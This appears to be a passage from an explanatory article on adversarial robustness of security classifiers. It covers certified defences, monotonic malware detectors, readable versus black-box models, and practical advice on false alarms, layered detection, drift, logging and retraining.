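The formula allows for the worst possible classifier, meaning the one that is easiest to fool among all those that give the same answer on 90% of the noisy copies. That classifier has a flat boundary 1.28 standard deviations from the input, a distance of 0.64, because 90% of a bell curve lies on the near side of that point. Moving the input to the boundary produces a tie, and any smaller move leaves the original answer ahead.

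Here random tests lead to a worst-case guarantee, although the random tests discussed earlier revealed little about the worst case. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original classifier, which may be as fragile as before. It also comes with a confidence level, because pA is estimated. If all of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same answer, pA is 0.997 or more by the 3/n rule, and R is about 1.37 for σ = 0.5. If a million copies all received the same answer, R would rise only to about 2.26.

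R measures total distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and it can allow very little change. Changing every input of a 224-by-224 colour image by just 1/255 moves the image a distance of about 1.5, well outside a radius of 0.64. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) reports a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet for distances below 127/255, or about 0.5. At the time, no other certified defence had been shown to be feasible on full-size ImageNet photos.

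Adding a little noise to each byte makes no sense for a program, because changing a byte by one may turn it into a completely different instruction. *RS-Del* (2023) deletes bytes at random instead, and its certificates cover changes up to a limited edit distance, the number of individual edits needed to turn one file into the other. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024), *RS-Del* has a certified accuracy of 91% for edits of up to 128 bytes.

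Other methods divide the file into chunks, classify each chunk separately, and take the majority label. Suppose a program has 70 chunks classified as malicious and 30 as harmless. An attacker who can overwrite at most 19 chunks can't change the result, because at least 51 would still be classified as malicious. But an attacker who can also add material could add 41 chunks that are classified as harmless, giving a harmless majority of 71 to 70 without changing the original program.

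In *CertTA*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider changes that attackers can actually make to network traffic, such as padding packets, delaying them and inserting dummy ones. Their method works with many types of model. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares certificates with the results of attacks on an intrusion detector. Robustness measured under attack was higher than certified accuracy in every comparison, by up to 30 percentage points.

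This gap doesn't mean the detector is 30 points safer than its certificate. The certificates were cautious because they used only 200 noisy copies of each input. The two figures also count different things, since measured robustness leaves out inputs the detector already misclassified before any attack. Finally, the attacks came from a substitute model, and an adaptive attack on the smoothed detector itself might have succeeded more often.

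### Changes outside the certificate

A certificate covers only a stated set of changes. As with adversarial training, a limit on the size of the change suits photographs better than malware. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out that the victim never looks at the program's bytes, so the attacker needs only a program that still steals the passwords or encrypts the disk.

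*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* makes the same point about its own measurements. A malicious file with 1,000 changed bytes is as useful to the attacker as one with 10, and changing a comment of any length in a web page doesn't alter how the page looks. Counting bytes is still a fair way to compare defences, because attacks generally get easier when the attacker can change more bytes. But 128 bytes is only about 0.01% of a million-byte program, and several published attacks get past certified detectors with larger edits.

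*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) certifies robustness to changes in a program's measured features instead of its bytes. The difficulty remains, because one simple edit to a program can change many features at once, and the operator still has to work out which edits stay inside the certified set.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* defines robustness using a list of transformations instead of a distance. The transformations include adding useless sections or system calls. A detector is robust if, whenever it flags a program, it also flags everything the attacker can make from that program with these transformations. This describes the threat much better than a distance does, because the attacker can make transformations of any size and number.

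The guarantee then covers only the changes on the list. Attackers also encrypt their malware and attach a small routine that decrypts it when it runs. If the list includes encryption, a detector that reads only the file would have to flag encrypted harmless software too, because it looks much like encrypted malware. If the list leaves encryption out, the guarantee doesn't cover one of the most common things attackers do.

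Certificates also give limited help with troubleshooting. When a proof fails, the operator gets a counterexample, a timeout or a small radius, but no explanation. Katz and colleagues found that 35 of the ACAS Xu networks violated one of the properties they checked, because "clear of conflict" could be the worst-rated advice even when the other aircraft was far away and much slower. Verification revealed this behaviour, but people had to work out that the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, and it was people who decided that this was acceptable.

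A classifier can also have a fault that a successful proof does not reveal. If a classifier recognises wolves by the snow around them, a proof could correctly certify its robustness on every photo in its test set, because no small change to the pixels removes the snow. The classifier would still fail to recognise a wolf in a meadow.

### Why proofs about ordinary software go further

AI systems made rapid progress in 2026 at writing machine-checked proofs about ordinary software. They also help build verifiers for neural networks. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University used an AI coding tool to create one such verifier, Vibecheck, in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, settling 3,108 claims with no incorrect answers recorded.

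Better tools will reduce the number of timeouts, but proofs about ordinary software also have the advantage that a programmer can write down what the program must do. A sorting program, for example, must return the same items in order for every possible list. A proof of that claim covers all inputs, and a failed attempt usually points to a particular step in the code. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes the common view of neural networks as programs that emerge from data, without people directly guiding how they do the computation. Developers use them for tasks where nobody can write the rule down. For example, the antivirus verdicts used to label EMBER2024's examples don't provide a definition that a verifier could check a detector against. So verifiers prove that a network's answer stays the same near inputs whose answer people already know.

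## Would a model that people can read be more robust?

An organisation could choose a model that people can read, like the three-feature spam filter, instead of using testing and proof to manage one that nobody understands. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that it should do so wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

### Readable from the start

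Rudin objects to building a black box and then a second model to explain it. The second model can't match the black box everywhere, because otherwise people could use it instead. It may also give the same outputs while relying on different features, as Trustee's tree did for the VPN detector. Engineers then have two models to troubleshoot instead of one when something goes wrong.

Rudin calls a model interpretable if people have constrained its form to make it useful to someone or consistent with what they know about the subject. A short list of if-then rules is one example. Sparsity (having few parts) is often a good measure of readability, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

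Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate, at least for tables of data with meaningful features, though many researchers assume they are. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by interpreting the results, which revealed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. In another case, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use and that takes more than 130 factors.

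Rudin had not yet encountered a high-stakes task that needed a black-box model. But her examples come from medicine, criminal justice, energy and finance, where the inputs rarely come from someone trying to defeat the model.

Jacobs and colleagues consider replacing black boxes with readable models "in general impractical" in network security, because the patterns in network traffic are too complex for people to design such models by hand. Their own results weaken this objection. Several of the black boxes they examined scored highly because of shortcuts, so those scores don't show that the task needs a black box.

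### Accuracy in recent comparisons

The newest comparisons have mixed results. In *IDSForge*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) built an intrusion detector from readable rules. Each rule gives ranges for harmless traffic to a particular server, such as a mean packet length between 120 and 860 bytes. A flow that fits no rule triggers an alarm, and the conditions it violates show why. The detector had an F1 of at least 98.79% on six public datasets, about the same as two detectors trained on labelled attacks.

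On one of those datasets, CIC-IDS2017, it needed 15,850 rules. An analyst can read the rule that a flow narrowly missed, but nobody can keep the whole set in mind. Rudin accepts large models like this, whose individual explanations are small. The high score also calls for some caution, because Trustee exposed two shortcuts in CIC-IDS2017.

A readable model did worse than the best black boxes at detecting Android malware. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, trained detectors on apps from 2021, updated them every month with 400 new labels, and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. The test is hard because apps change, and 85% of the distinct text strings in the test period, such as permissions and web addresses, never appeared in the training year. Drebin, a linear detector with one weight per string, had an F1 of 30.5 out of 100. The best earlier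 neural network reached 43.6, and a new one by Herzog and colleagues reached 48.1. Some black boxes did no better than Drebin.

### Readable filters that were easy to evade

If opacity were the main cause of fragility, linear detectors should resist attack better. Lowd and Meek tested two spam filters in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). The filters work like the three-feature one, but with a weight for each word, and were trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. They had almost 290,000 features, so nobody could read a whole filter at once, but anyone could look up the effect of adding a particular word.

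A spammer can defeat such a filter by adding words that are common in legitimate email. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because spammers already used them. Words that were common in news or ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better. With the best list for each filter, adding fewer than 150 words got half of the blocked spam through, and a spammer who could send test messages to the filter needed only 30.

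The more accurate of the two filters also had more extreme weights. The word with its most negative weight provided 63% of the change needed to get a typical blocked message through, compared with 13% for the other filter. An attacker who found a few such words could therefore get many blocked messages through.

In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) tried to fix this weakness in Drebin by limiting the size of each weight. If an attacker changes K features, the score can fall by at most the sum of the K largest weights, ignoring their signs. Drebin's largest weight was about 2.5 on average, and the limit reduced it to 0.5. To lower the score by 5, an attacker would therefore have to change at least two features with the original detector and at least ten with the new one.

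The experiment agreed with this reasoning. Against an attacker who knew all the weights, Drebin's detection rate fell to 60% after two changed features, while the modified detector's fell that far only after fifteen. Detection without an attack was only slightly worse. (Both rates allow false alarms on 1% of harmless apps.)

Demontis and colleagues point out that this defence conflicts with sparsity. A detector that relies on five features is easy to read, but an attacker has only five features to change. Spreading the weight over thousands of features makes evasion harder but also makes the detector harder to read.

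Spreading the weights helps when an attacker can change only a few features but can change each one completely. It wouldn't have protected the classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s, because the damage there depends on the total size of the weights, not on how evenly they are spread.

Even in malware detection, spreading the weights makes attacks harder but does not prevent them. Herzog and colleagues tested both linear detectors against an attacker who knew the model and could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. All the malware that the detectors had previously caught then evaded them. Most of the black-box detectors did just as badly.

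Readability didn't make the detectors easier to repair by retraining either. In another test, the attacker disguised all the malware from January 2022 on, and analysts could label disguised apps for the monthly updates. Drebin's F1 score fell to 0, and the version with evenly spread weights fell to 5.5. The two most accurate neural networks adapted much better, scoring 32.3 and 36.7, though several other black boxes stayed below 10.

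### A score that can only go up

Some constraints make a detector more predictable without making it readable. A monotonic classifier is one whose score never falls when an input feature rises:

if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ for every feature i, then f(x) ≤ f(x′)

For example, suppose a malware detector uses three yes/no features and blocks any program that scores 4 or more:

score = 3 × encrypts many files + 2 × starts with the computer − 4 × contains text from a well-known game

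A ransomware program that encrypts files and starts with the computer scores 5, so the detector blocks it. If the attacker pastes in the game's text, the score falls to 1 and the program gets through. A monotonic version can't have negative weights, so the lowest weight the game text can have is 0, and nothing the attacker adds can bring the ransomware's score below 5.

The drawback is a false alarm on a real game that encrypts its saved files and starts with the computer. The game used to score 1, but now it scores 5, the same as the ransomware. Changing the threshold won't help, because the game's text was the only thing that distinguished it from the ransomware.

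A neural network can be monotonic too. In the two-unit network, raising x1 sometimes lowered the score because h2 had a weight of −3. If all the weights in a ReLU network are zero or positive, raising an input can't lower any unit's output or the final score. An engineer who can't follow the calculation in such a network still knows which way the score will move, though not how far.

This guarantee is useful only if the features are easy for attackers to raise and hard to lower. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, therefore examined each type of feature. An attacker can easily make a program open extra files, but can't easily remove file operations that the malware needs. A digital signature from a trusted company is easy to remove but hard to obtain, so the researchers reversed that feature, making 1 mean "not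 signed by this company". They dropped features that attackers can change in both directions, such as the network addresses a program contacts.

Proportions are also unsafe. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* explains that an attacker may be unable to remove a string, but can reduce any one byte value's share of the file by adding other bytes. The paper also proves that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic classifier on suitably processed features, but the result doesn't require that people can understand those features.

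### What monotonic detectors cost

Incer and colleagues tested their monotonic detector on 1.1 million programs. It found 61.9% of the malware, while an ordinary detector found 74.6%, and both raised false alarms on about 1% of harmless programs. Not all of the loss comes from the monotonic constraint, because the monotonic detector also had only about half as many features.

An organisation can recover most of the loss by using both detectors and blocking a program if either flags it. One such combination found 73% of the malware, again with about 1% false alarms. The monotonic detector caught 56% by itself, and an attacker limited to the easy changes couldn't disguise any of that malware.

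The loss of accuracy was smaller in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), where monotonic classifiers averaged 99% accuracy on a small dataset, compared with 99.9% for an ordinary neural network. But their false-alarm rate was "under 2%", compared with 0.07% for the network, a difference that would matter to a company that scans millions of documents.

Herzog and colleagues compared ordinary and monotonic versions of several Android detectors. The last column gives the share of detected malware that the fully informed attacker got past the detectors by adding code.

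| Detector | Type | F1 without an attack | Evaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | linear | 30.5 | 100% |
| Drebin+ | linear, monotonic | 23.6 | 0% |
| LightGBM | many decision trees | 38.1 | 100% |
| MonoGBT | many decision trees, monotonic | 23.9 | 0% |
| DeepDrebin | neural network | 37.5 | 100% |
| DeepDrebin+ | neural network, monotonic | 13.1 | 0% |
| DeepSets | neural network | 48.1 | 96.5% |
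| MalSets | neural network, monotonic | 38.4 | 0% |

MalSets, the most accurate of the monotonic detectors, is also one of the hardest to read. A text encoder turns each string from the app into 3,072 numbers, and a small neural network turns those into 200 values. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps only the largest value found in any string. It then adds up these maximums using weights that can't be negative. Adding a string to the app can raise a maximum but never lower it, so it can't lower the score. The small network can still have negative weights, which probably helps explain why MalSets loses less accuracy than DeepDrebin+, where every weight must be positive.

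This is strong evidence that robustness to a given kind of change doesn't require readability. MalSets beat the readable monotonic detector by almost 15 points and was more accurate than ordinary Drebin even without an attack. But the experiment covers only attacks that add features. An attacker who can hide or remove the malicious features could still lower the score.

Microsoft also uses monotonic models. It reports that it added the first ones to its Defender antivirus product in late 2018 and later had three. They find less malware overall than ordinary models, so the company runs both kinds together. According to Microsoft, one of the monotonic models blocks malware that no other model catches on an average of 200,000 devices a month. The company doesn't give a false-alarm rate. It says the monotonic design is key to stopping attacks like the one on Cylance.

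Microsoft's experience also shows that assumptions about attackers can fail. Incer and colleagues assumed it was nearly impossible for malware to get a trusted signature, but Microsoft describes criminals who impersonated real businesses to get signing certificates. Microsoft's monotonic models therefore ignore signatures.

Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, including researchers at the security company Kaspersky, applied the same idea to logs of what a program does as it runs (*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection*, 2018). Each new line in the log can raise the estimated probability that the program is malicious, but never lower it. An antivirus product can therefore stop a program as soon as the estimate crosses the threshold, because later activity couldn't have cleared the program.

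### Do robust networks become easier to interpret?

There is also evidence that making a model robust can make it easier to read. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, who reported that robust networks are less accurate on ordinary photos, found that adversarial training changes a network's gradients. Researchers can display a gradient as a picture or follow it to alter a photo.

When researchers follow an ordinary network's gradient to change a photo so that it scores higher as a dog, they usually get a grainy version of the original. With an adversarially trained network, the photo begins to look like a dog. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found them with randomised smoothing, so they are not unique to adversarial training.

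The photo example suggests why. Once adversarial training has made a network rely on shape instead of texture, its gradient points towards changes in shape, which people can see. On this account, robustness and interpretability both follow from which patterns the network uses, rather than robustness directly producing interpretability.

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, reversed the experiment. They trained classifiers to have perceptually aligned gradients and found that this made them significantly more robust, and that better alignment brought more robustness. This fits the idea of a common cause, since a network can hardly have such gradients while relying on patterns that people can't see.

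However, a network can have perceptually aligned gradients without being highly robust. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports this in networks trained against only very small input changes. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) calls the mechanism behind these gradients "still unclear" and proposes that they depend on robustness to changes that make an image unlike real ones.

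An aligned gradient also makes a network interpretable only in a limited way. It shows that the network responds to things people recognise, but it is the slope at one input and may not predict the effect of a larger change. The weights of the linear classifier of 3s and 7s predict the effect of any change, but they look like nothing recognisable. These findings come from images and have no obvious equivalent for a malware detector, since people can't judge at a glance whether a change to a program's bytes makes it look more malicious.

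### Does readability help attackers?

A readable model could show attackers how to evade it. Drebin, for example, highlights the features that contributed most to its decision, including those that made an app look harmless. An attacker who saw them would know which features to add to a malicious app.

Rudin replies that if people can game a model once they know how it works, its designers probably chose the wrong measure. Improving a credit score should require becoming more creditworthy, so publishing the rules should do no harm. This is a good standard for malware detection, but many detectors don't meet it. Adding text from a game to a program lowers its score without making it less harmful. A monotonic detector comes closer to Rudin's standard, because the attacker has to remove something suspicious to lower the score. Incer and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew their whole model,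 so their guarantee doesn't depend on secrecy.

Secrecy does give other detectors some protection. Herzog and colleagues' fully informed attacker got an average of 96.4% of otherwise detected malware past the Android detectors that weren't monotonic. An attacker who knew which features the detectors used and could see their scores, but not the models themselves, succeeded 89.5% of the time. One who knew nothing about the features and added harmless code at random succeeded 62.3% of the time. Outsiders also found a way past Cylance's model, which was both secret and opaque.

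Defenders can also restrict what attackers learn without making the model harder for their own staff to understand. Microsoft runs many of its models in the cloud, so attackers have to test new malware against them where the company can watch. An operator can likewise show explanations to its analysts but not to whoever sent the file.

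## What follows for people who deploy classifiers in security?

A company that runs its malware detector in the cloud can watch attackers test new files against it. Attackers choose their inputs, try again when they fail and reuse what has worked for others, so a detector that misses one file in a hundred may soon receive many copies of that file. Most users of machine learning don't face such attackers. A photo app that misclassifies one picture in a hundred, for example, will probably keep about the same error rate.

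### Repeated tries

By Krasser's calculation, which Hoffman quotes, an attacker with 500 independent tries has a 99.3% chance of getting past a detector that stops 99% of attempts. The attacker has an even chance after 69 tries. Against a detector that stops 99.9% of attempts, 500 tries still give a 39% chance.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose the detector misses 1% of malware because it never recognises a few families, and it always recognises the rest. An attacker who sends 500 versions of one program then has a 1% chance of success, because all the versions share the features that determine whether the detector recognises the program.

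An attacker who learns from each attempt can do better than this calculation suggests. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US standards agency NIST, says that recent attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, even when the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. The 99% figure also usually comes from tests on ordinary malware, not the kind this attacker sends. So for a given number of tries, the attacker's true chance of success could be well above or well below the calculated one, and the operator of a black box can't tell which by inspecting the model.

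### Rare attacks and false alarms

Because harmless files vastly outnumber malicious ones, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company scans a million files, 100 of them malicious, with a detector that finds 99% of malware and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless files. It flags 99 malicious files and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only 9% of the alarms are real. Catching the last malicious file would barely change that percentage. To make half the alarms real, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.01%.

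At the 1% false-alarm rate used to test the public EMBER2024 detector, fewer than one in 100 alarms on the same million files would be real.

False alarms also affect which products people keep. For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 people who use, build or manage security classifiers. Interviewees said they or their customers would throw out a tool that raised too many false alarms, but they were more forgiving of missed attacks, partly because other tools might catch them. Losing accuracy to gain robustness is therefore a bigger problem when it means more false alarms.

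### May the classifier act alone?

The company could let its detector delete every file it flags. That would stop most attacks within seconds, but it would also destroy about 1,000 harmless files. Having people check first would take 183 hours at ten minutes per alarm.

A compromise is to act automatically on the clearest cases and send the rest to a person. One manager told Mink and colleagues that a company could investigate by hand anything the model was less than 70% certain about. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial phishing-page detector that sends uncertain cases to analysts. Researchers examined 4,600 of these cases and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had mostly used simple tricks, such as cropping, masking or blurring images, and had not calculated gradients.

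This compromise works only when an attack leaves the model uncertain. An attacker who can see the score can keep changing a file until the model classifies it as harmless with high confidence.

If people can read a model, they can decide which of its reasons are good enough to act on. They might let it delete files that match a rule no harmless file should match, and hold the other files it flags. With a black box, they have to rely on measured results, which cover only the kinds of file they tested. For other kinds, it is safer to limit the classifier to reversible actions, such as quarantining a file. CSET similarly advises decision-makers to set thresholds for critical security settings that limit the damage when machine learning fails.

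### What else stands behind it?

After the Cylance bypass, the CERT Coordination Center advised customers to have a second layer of detection in front of the antivirus product, such as a network intrusion detection system, a web proxy or a mail server that scans downloads. *Machine learning principles*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, suggests if-then rules outside the model. Ten of the 18 people whom Mink and colleagues interviewed already used machine learning and rules together, and one researcher estimated that rules could handle more than 90% of detection in industry.

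How much a second detector helps depends on how the company combines it with the first. Suppose the second detector finds 95% of malware, wrongly flags 1% of harmless files, and makes its mistakes independently of the first.

| The company blocks a file if | Malicious files blocked (of 100) | Harmless files blocked | Share of blocked files that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first detector flags it | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
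| both detectors flag it | 94 | 10 | 90% |
| either detector flags it | almost 100 | 11,000 | 0.9% |

Blocking a file only if both detectors flag it removes nearly all the false alarms, but an attacker then has to fool only one of them. Blocking a file if either detector flags it means the attacker has to fool both, but it produces eleven times as many false alarms.

The table also assumes that detectors miss files independently, which is doubtful here too. In the netUnicorn experiments, four models of different kinds learned the same shortcut from the same data. Two detectors that share a shortcut will miss the same files, so the second adds little protection. An engineer can compare the features that readable models use, but with black boxes has to collect files that got past the first detector and count how many the second one catches. If the second detector normally finds 95% of malware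 but catches only 10 of 200 such files, it is a poor backup.

Layers of defense are less likely to fail together if they use different evidence. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, point out that attackers can easily disguise a program's contents with "packing" tools, without using adversarial examples. A second detector that reads the same disguised file may also fail, but one that monitors what the program does when it runs has a better chance of catching it.

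### Noticing drift and unfamiliar files

A classifier can also become less accurate without anyone attacking it, through concept drift, which is a change over time in how the inputs relate to the correct label. For example, ordinary software companies might start using a compression tool that only malware authors used before, so its traces would no longer indicate malware.

The NCSC asks operators to plan how they would notice a sudden rise in errors, and warns that they can't rely on the model to report it. They can quickly check for changes in the inputs and scores because this requires no labels. But a change in the inputs may not matter. If the average number of links per email rises by one, the owner of the three-feature spam filter knows that the average score will rise by 1.5. In a neural network, the effect depends on all the other features, so the operator needs correctly labelled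 recent examples to check whether accuracy has fallen.

Raff and colleagues recommend having people carefully label a random sample of the classifier's decisions. This works well for common errors but poorly for rare attacks. Suppose analysts check 3,000 of the files that the company's detector let through and find no malware. By the 3/n rule, up to one in 1,000 of all the files it let through could be malicious, or about 1,000 in the million. That is ten times as many malicious files as there were to begin with, so the audit wouldn't show that the detector had caught any.

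Analysts will find more missed attacks if they focus on suspicious files, such as those close to the threshold or those that another layer flagged. In the phishing example, about 2% of the uncertain cases were adversarial, probably a much higher share than in a random sample of web pages.

The NCSC also recommends checking for inputs unlike the training data. One method it lists treats an input as unfamiliar if the model gives no category a high probability. However, a network can give a category a very high probability even when the input is far from anything in its training data. Suppose the two-unit network learned from traffic measurements between 0 and 2. If both measurements are 10, h1 is 19, h2 is 0 and the score is 38, far above the alarm threshold of 0.5. Checking that each measurement is within its usual range would catch this case and doesn't require understanding the model.

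Such checks are better at finding accidents than attacks, because an adversarial example may look much like the training data. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a proof that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly.

### What to keep for later diagnosis

SpamAssassin adds a header to each email listing the rules that the email matched, so an administrator can often diagnose a mistake from the email alone. A neural network outputs only a score, so to find out why it made a mistake, an engineer has to rerun the same model on the same file, then change parts of the file and see what happens.

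The company therefore has to keep, along with the score, the file or its extracted features, the threshold, what people later decided about the file, and the exact versions of the model and of the program that extracts the features. For borderline cases it should also record the hardware, since some networks in the verification competition produced different outputs on different machines. If an analyst relied on an explanation from LIME or SHAP, the company should save that too, because rerunning the method may give a different one.

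Old versions of a model are worth keeping because an engineer who has only this week's version may be unable to reproduce last week's failure. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* that a weakness may be short-lived if an organisation updates its model continuously, or may exist only in a locally adjusted copy.

The training data are worth keeping as well. Jacobs and colleagues could explain the VPN detector's behaviour only by finding the missing headers in its dataset. The NCSC advises organisations to consider how long after acting on a model's output they might have to explain or defend the action, and whether they would need the logs, the parameters or the training data to do so. It also recommends giving detailed outputs only to the staff who need them, because the details would also help an attacker.

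### When to retrain

The clearest reason to retrain is a fall in accuracy on recent, correctly labelled examples. Raff and colleagues add that a new model may no longer be vulnerable to attacks that worked on the old one, and they suggest that even quarterly retraining would help. They cite a study in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers who knew everything about it.

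The Gmail study gives a similar figure, 35%, for files made to fool a single substitute for Magika. An old version of a detector is a kind of substitute for the new one, so perhaps a third of the old attacks would still work after retraining. An attacker with a large collection could quickly find out which ones.

Retraining on data collected during use can also let attackers influence the model by sending misleading examples. The NCSC therefore recommends tracking the source of new data and being able to return to an earlier version.

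Rules are quicker to change than models. One engineer told Mink and colleagues that fixing an error in a rule means adding a clause, whereas fixing it in a model means collecting many examples of that case and retraining. Another interviewee used simple rules to stop new attacks until a longer-term solution was ready. But rules may stop working sooner. One manager estimated that even signatures written by the best people last 30 to 90 days, while a model lasts 90 days to six months.

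### How to check a repair

The NCSC says that a retrained model should be "treated as a new model". It may misclassify inputs that the old model classified correctly, and its results may differ most on inputs that the old model could barely handle. So an engineer needs to test it on more than the file that prompted the retraining.

Running the old and new versions on the same traffic shows where they differ. Comparing totals isn't enough, because each version might flag 0.1% of harmless files but flag different ones. The owner of a black box can't list every change in advance, as the owner of the spam filter could, and has to look through the files on which the two versions disagree. The test won't show how the versions differ on kinds of file that didn't arrive while it ran.

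The 3/n rule shows how much testing it takes to check a new model for new false alarms. If the model raises none on 30,000 randomly chosen harmless files, the engineer can be 95% confident that it raises them on fewer than one in 10,000 harmless files. A company that scans a million files could still get up to 100 new false alarms.

Resistance to attack needs a separate test. CERT recommends free toolkits such as CleverHans and Foolbox, which generate adversarial examples. Testing with them is a useful minimum, but they contain only known attacks, and many defences that passed such tests later failed against attacks designed to defeat them.

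Sometimes a model can't be fully repaired. Musser and colleagues expect organisations to leave some models running with known weaknesses and to limit the harm in other ways. Switching a model off may affect a system that depends on it in ways that are hard to predict.

### Is a robust model worth the cost?

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies don't need robust models, because other measures can manage the risk of attack at a lower cost. Their argument rests on a simple comparison. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the company would give up for a robust model. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model makes mistakes on attacks only as often as on other inputs:

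errors of the ordinary model = (1 − p)(1 − A) + p

errors of the robust model = 1 − A + z

Suppose an ordinary model is 95% accurate on normal inputs but misclassifies every attack. If 1% of inputs are attacks, its overall accuracy is 95% × 99%, or 94.05%. A robust model must be at least that accurate overall to be worth building, even if it costs nothing extra to train.

This treats all mistakes as equally costly. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that a successful attack may cost far more than an ordinary mistake. For example, a bank may be able to recover a loan it approved by accident, but not one that a criminal has moved abroad. If an attack costs r times as much, the break-even loss becomes

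z = A × r × p / (1 − p + r × p)

The company could give up 8.7 percentage points of accuracy if r = 10, and 48 points if r = 100. But if only one input in a million is an attack, even r = 10,000 justifies a loss of only 0.94 points. The acceptable loss depends almost entirely on r and p, which companies rarely know, and a random audit can't measure p when attacks are that rare.

Raff and colleagues also examined eight well-known cases and found that simpler measures would have helped in most of them. Criminals in China used stolen photos and deepfakes to get past a tax office's face recognition system and obtained $77 million through false invoices. Requiring people to register in person and giving them a cryptographic key would have made this much harder. When researchers got past Proofpoint's spam filter, other parts of the company's system still worked.

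In the exceptional case of Cylance, Raff and colleagues consider robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies, because anyone could buy the product and study it. They also recommend robust models for governments, for banks, and for companies whose models are built into other companies' software.

CSET and CERT are closer to this position than the paper's title suggests. CSET wants developers to build systems that are provably robust to real-world threats, but it also wants non-ML safeguards because it expects that machine learning "will never be foolproof". CERT likewise recommends keeping rules and signatures. Both write mainly about security products, where Raff and colleagues' exceptions often apply. A company that buys an antivirus product can follow the paper's advice and spend its money on other layers of defense, but the vendor still needs to make the product robust.

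A company can also run a monotonic detector alongside an ordinary one, as Incer and colleagues did. This gives some guaranteed protection against attacks that only add material, with little loss of accuracy.

### Do analysts benefit from explanations?

Security staff say they want explanations. Mink and colleagues described four kinds to 18 interviewees: highlighted features, the model's confidence, similar examples, and highlights from the item's history. Between 14 and 16 thought each kind would be helpful, though two thought none of the four would meet their needs. At work, only seven had seen confidence scores, and only three or four had seen each of the other kinds.

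Ten people mentioned wanting explanations to check whether the model was right, and nine mentioned wanting them to understand the attack. Most explanation methods serve the first purpose better. One manager compared machine learning to a car's "check engine light", which shows that something is wrong but not what to do about it. He wanted to know who was attacking and which network addresses to block, which a list of feature attributions doesn't show.

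Some interviewees worried that explanations would overload analysts or mislead them into dismissing a real attack. The second risk is serious when ten out of eleven alarms are false, because an analyst who expects a false alarm may accept any plausible reason to close it.

Readable rules didn't solve the problem either. When a complicated rule raised an alarm, the manager's staff often had to find the person who wrote it and ask what it meant. Another interviewee tested rules and models in much the same way, by running them on past data.

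Only four of the 18 practitioners named robustness to attack as an important factor in choosing a tool. The other 14 may be underestimating the danger, or they may have seen few such attacks. The sample is small, and Mink and colleagues don't claim that it represents the profession.

The people interviewed described what they believe would help, but few studies have tested whether it improves their decisions. In *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications*, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues reviewed more than 300 papers and classified 75 in detail. More than half of those 75 used explanations to support the people who work with a model, but only 14% of that group included a study with users. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiment with dog classifiers, explanations made people more cautious but rarely led them to reject a faulty model, which suggests that developers shouldn't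 assume explanations help.

### Cheaper probing

Musser and colleagues reported in 2023 that most known attacks on learned models had taken place in research settings. Raff and colleagues also judged many attacks unlikely because of the effort involved, but they expected attackers to turn to the classifier once it became the easiest part of a system to defeat.

That point could come sooner if attackers use AI themselves. CSET warns that the most sophisticated ones may use machine learning to counter defences built on it.

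AI agents could also help attackers by making each try cheaper. If a detector stops 99% of attempts and tries are independent, the first success takes 100 tries on average. At $20 of skilled work per try, that costs $2,000, so an attacker who expects to gain $500 won't bother. If an AI agent cuts the cost to 20 cents per try, the average cost of a success falls to $20.

Attackers gain most from cheap tries against products that run on the customer's own computer, because they can buy a copy and test files without anyone noticing. A cloud service can limit how many files each user may submit, and the NCSC recommends logging queries and slowing down suspicious users. These limits still work when each query is cheap, although an attacker may get round them by opening many accounts. Lower costs also make other methods, such as phishing, more attractive, so attackers may not spend the money they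 save on fooling classifiers.

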